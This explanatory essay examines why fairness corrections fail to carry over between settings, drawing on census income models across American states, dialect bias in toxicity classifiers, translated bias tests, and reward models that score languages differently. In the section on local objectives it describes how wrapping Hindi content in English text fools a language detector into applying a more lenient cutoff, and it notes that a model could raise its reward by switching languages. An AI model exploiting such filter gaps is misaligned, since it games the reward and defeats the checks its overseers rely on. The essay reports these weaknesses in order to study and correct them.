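*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two usually unstated assumptions on which fairness methods rely. It distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability, from the data that stand in for them, such as a test score.

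Under the first assumption, "what you see is what you get", the data show the facts that matter. For any two people, the difference between them in the data is nearly the same as the true difference:

|true difference − difference in the data| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number, such as 0.01. Under the second assumption, "we're all equal", the groups are nearly alike in the qualities that matter, so any large gap between them in the data comes from how those qualities were measured.

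Suppose applicants to a college average 600 points on an admission test in group A and 540 in group B. If the scores measure ability accurately, the college should use one cutoff for everyone. If the groups are equally able on average, it should add 60 points to every score in group B. It may also be that only part of the gap reflects a difference in ability.

| Part of the 60-point gap that is real | Result of one cutoff for everyone | Result of adding 60 points to group B |
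|---|---|---|
| 60 points ("what you see is what you get") | Correct | Group B's scores are 60 points too high |
| 20 points | Group B's scores are 40 points too low | Group B's scores are 20 points too high |
| None ("we're all equal") | Group B's scores are 60 points too low | Correct |

The test scores are identical in all three rows, so nobody can choose the right correction from them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example from criminal justice. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, a model trained on arrests will overstate that group's risk, but usually nobody can measure how often each group really reoffends.

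Friedler and colleagues add that someone can adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it as a fact. A college may accept that group B is less prepared, attribute the gap to worse schools, and decide not to hold it against the applicants. Better measurement can't settle whether that policy is right. Two colleges with the same data could need different corrections because they have different aims.

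Their paper ties the first assumption to methods that treat similar individuals alike, and the second to methods that treat groups alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that either kind of method can express either assumption, so the real disagreement is between the assumptions. This makes the check harder for someone reusing a tool, because the type of formula doesn't reveal which assumption its designer made.

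### French lighting kits and generators

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the trap with fieldwork by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich. They say that light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. But Akrich, in her chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), reports that the lighting kits served their users badly while villagers in Senegal found good uses for the generators.

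Akrich argues that designers build their guesses about users' skills, motives and surroundings into the object. She calls the result a script. In her example, a lighting kit had a solar panel, a battery and a lamp. Its designers used nonstandard plugs and watertight batteries so that nobody could damage it by tampering. They kept the wires short to avoid losing power, and left out a separate wall switch because someone might use it to get into the circuit.

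Each design choice was reasonable in France. But in Africa, people couldn't fit the kit to rooms of different sizes, couldn't buy new tubes or batteries outside the capital, and often couldn't reach the switch on the lamp. The contractor told them not to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year. The designers had been negotiating with a donor agency and a government, which both wanted a kit that couldn't fail and wouldn't have to use it themselves.

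The generators had a different script. A public agency bought them for village youth groups, whose members borrowed them or rented them out. Akrich attributes the ease of renting partly to the fuel tank, which separated the cost of the machine, paid by the agency, from the cost of fuel, paid by each borrower. A solar panel might supply the same electricity, but it has no tank to show how much a borrower has used. An engineer who compared only power output would miss the feature that made renting simple.

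A pretrial risk score also has a script, which includes the assumptions that a judge will read the score and a clerk will record why people miss court. Its designer may not be able to list all these assumptions in advance. Akrich says the plugs hadn't struck her as important before she left Paris. She noticed them only when she saw people trying to use the kits.

### Fairness corrections across American states

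In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested how well fairness corrections carry over from one setting to another within one country. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the same data set, taken from a 1994 census survey, to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Only about one in nine women and one in eight Black people in the data earned that much, so a model could be right about most of them by always predicting "no". A simple model was 93% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall. When Ding and colleagues lowered the income threshold to around $25,000, making predictions equal across groups reduced accuracy much more. A method's success on this benchmark therefore depended partly on the choice of threshold.

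They then built new data sets for all 50 states and trained income models on each. One correction sets a separate cutoff for each racial group so that the model predicts a high income for the same share of each group. This lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and close to 5% in others. When the researchers applied a model corrected in one state to another, the gap between groups often came back, by an amount they couldn't predict.

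This happens because the cutoffs are fitted to one state's scores. If 40% of white people in that state score above 0.5 and 40% of Black people score above 0.4, those two cutoffs produce equal rates. In a state where 52% of Black people score above 0.4 and the white rate is still 40%, the same cutoffs produce a gap of 12 points.

The correction can also be applied to the whole country at once, which Ding and colleagues compared with correcting each state separately. The gap in the table is the share of white people predicted to earn over $50,000 minus the same share for Black people.

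| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| National model, no correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| National model, corrected | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| State models, no correction | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| State models, corrected | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The corrected state models were one point more accurate than the corrected national model, mainly because state models are more accurate even before correction. The correction lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases. States can also have gaps in opposite directions even when the national gap is near zero, so a designer has to decide whether equality should hold nationally or within each state.

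Fairness lasted better over time. A model that met the standard on 2014 data still met it on data from each year through 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly. This supports reuse in the same place for a few years, at least for a task as stable as predicting income.

### Toxicity scores and dialect

A measure can also fail when it moves between communities in one country. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined classifiers trained on two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. They compared tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, with tweets in English more typical of white Americans.

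| Harmless tweets wrongly labeled | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first data set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second data set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, so a developer who compared only those figures would have thought it worked better for the dialect's speakers. Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company, had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way to say the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95%.

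The error rates probably understate the problem, because they are calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If a worker marked a friendly greeting as offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's answer counted as correct. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of unlabeled tweets, and the classifiers marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often. To read that as bias, they had to assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average, which is a version of "we're all equal". They state this assumption in a footnote and add that checking it would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

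In an experiment, they asked workers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But the tweets were the same, so the labels depended on what workers knew about the author. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in five sets of Twitter data.

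### Bias tests in translation

Auditors often translate an English bias test and compare a model's scores in the two languages. Kumar (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models*, using 362 English test items, seven other languages and ten small open models. Each item pairs a stereotyped version of a text with a counter-stereotyped one, and the score measures which version the model rates as more likely. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The models averaged 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, so they look less biased in Hindi.

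Four invented items show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The Hindi average is perfectly neutral, but the model's preferences in Hindi are stronger. They cancel out because they point in different directions.

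Kumar found a pattern of this kind. Scores on the English items had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on reworded English versions, but only 0.23 with scores on Hindi translations. Rewording items within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84, so the Hindi scores weren't just noise. Bad translation explained little of the drop. Some translations were wrong, including one that turned the name Ebony into a kind of wood, but the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that an AI judge considered fully faithful. The models may hold different stereotypes in Hindi, or the items may mean something different there. Kumar's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and no native speakers reviewed the translations.

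### One reward for users everywhere

A county that adopts a risk score built elsewhere has at least decided to use it. When a company trains a general-purpose chatbot, the same reward shapes the chatbot's answers in every country where people use it, and nobody decides separately whether that reward suits each country.

In the earlier example of the woman with a job offer abroad, 60% of annotators wanted her to go. Suppose that is the share in one country, and only 30% of annotators in another would want her to go. If nine in ten annotators come from the first country, 57% of all annotators favor going. Because training turns a majority into near-certainty, a chatbot trained with the same settings as before would tell women in both countries to go about 94% of the time.

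Reward models can also score the same answer differently in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four AI judges professionally translated versions of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text online tended to get higher scores. When the same cutoff was used for every language and half of all answers passed, the share that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

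In one case, a question took for granted that free speech leads to hate speech. A reward model scored an answer that accepted this premise at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a single cutoff blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one. Yet in both languages the model correctly gave a higher score to an answer that challenged the premise.

The usual way of training reward models allows this shift in scores because, when both answers in a comparison are in Hindi, adding the same few points to each doesn't change the loss. The usual test can't detect the shift either, because it only checks whether the better of two answers scores higher. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models can tell good responses from poor ones across languages. That helps with ranking answers, but it doesn't make it safe to use a single cutoff for every language.

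The extra points from this shift cancel out when training compares several Hindi answers to one prompt, but they matter when a score is compared with a fixed cutoff or when a model can raise its score by switching languages. Zhou and colleagues found smaller but still substantial gaps of 14 to 33 points in two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, neither of which is now among the strongest models.

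Consistency across languages isn't always the right goal, though. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) found that models often answer the same question about a culture differently depending on the language. That is a fault if the question is about a Korean holiday. But if someone asks how much to tip, the answer should depend on where they are, which their language may not reveal. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Mexico City.

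### Adapting to changed data

Engineers have several ways to adapt a model to a place where the data look different. A simple one is to reweight the old data to resemble the new. Suppose 20% of defendants were under 25 in the county that supplied the old data, and 40% are in the new county. Each young defendant in the old data then gets a weight of 2, and each older one a weight of 0.75. This works well if young defendants behave alike in both counties.

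Selbst and colleagues accept that such methods make models somewhat more portable, but object that the methods represent a new context only as a change in the statistics of features and labels. Two counties could have identical statistics and still need different objectives if one gives flagged defendants a free ride to court and the other jails them. A false positive would be a small expense in the first county and a serious wrong in the second, but the methods would change nothing because the data match.

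An engineer can add those consequences to the loss function, but someone first has to find out what they are and decide how much they count. Reweighting the defendants' records does neither. The same limit applies over time. The American government's position on disparate impact changed in June 2026 without any change in the warehouse firm's applicants or selection rates.

### Local objectives

If one objective doesn't suit everyone, developers can set several. Ding and colleagues' results support this approach for American states. For reward models, the obvious approach is to set a separate cutoff for each language, but Zhou and colleagues showed that this can be bypassed. They put English text around Hindi content, and a standard language detector labeled 44% of these prompts as English. The filter then applied the English cutoff, which was more lenient on that test, and the share of answers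 accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

Smaller groups also provide less data, so a cutoff for a small state or a rare language may be based on a few dozen cases. And a local objective can build in local injustice. If officials in one region discriminate against a caste, an objective fitted to their past decisions will reproduce that discrimination. Someone still has to decide which parts of the objective a locality may change.

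### Moving the procedure

A team can also reuse the method for setting an objective without reusing the number it produced. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a bias test in India. American tests cover little about caste or tribe, so the researchers started by consulting experts on Indian society instead of translating one. With the experts' help, they chose more than 1,800 topics where stereotypes are likely to appear, then generated 20,000 scenarios and checked them by hand. The test covers 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes. It found strong negative biases against marginalized groups in 14 popular models, which a translated test would probably have missed.

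Of the three replies, this one comes closest to what Selbst and colleagues ask for, because people who know the setting get to redefine the problem. It is also slow and expensive, and its results can't be compared between countries, because the Indian test and an American one measure different things. The procedure also carries a script, since it assumes that there are experts to consult and that they can speak for people in the lowest castes. A company with one chatbot still has to combine what it learns in each country into a single training process, which brings back the problem of the 57% majority.

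### Checks before reuse

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to assume that any ready-made algorithm may need changes or may not work in the new setting at all, even if its makers call it fair. They also want developers to publish the intended uses and limits of their code, in the form of a user script. A team that is considering reuse can work through these checks:

1. Write down what happens after each output in the old setting and in the new one, and what each kind of error costs there. If the costs differ, choose the fairness formula again.
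2. State whether the correction assumes that the data show the facts or that the groups are alike, and look for local evidence. If the assumption is a policy, ask whoever is entitled to set policy in the new place.
3. Measure error rates for each group on local data, with labels from people who know the community. Overall accuracy isn't enough.
4. If the objective uses a cutoff, score the same content in every language or dialect and compare the scores themselves as well as the rankings.
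5. Have local people write some test items from scratch. If the results differ from those of the translated test, don't rely on the translated one.
6. Watch people use the system in the new setting before adopting it fully, since some of its assumptions will show only then.
7. Name someone there who can change the objective or stop its use. If nobody can, don't move it.
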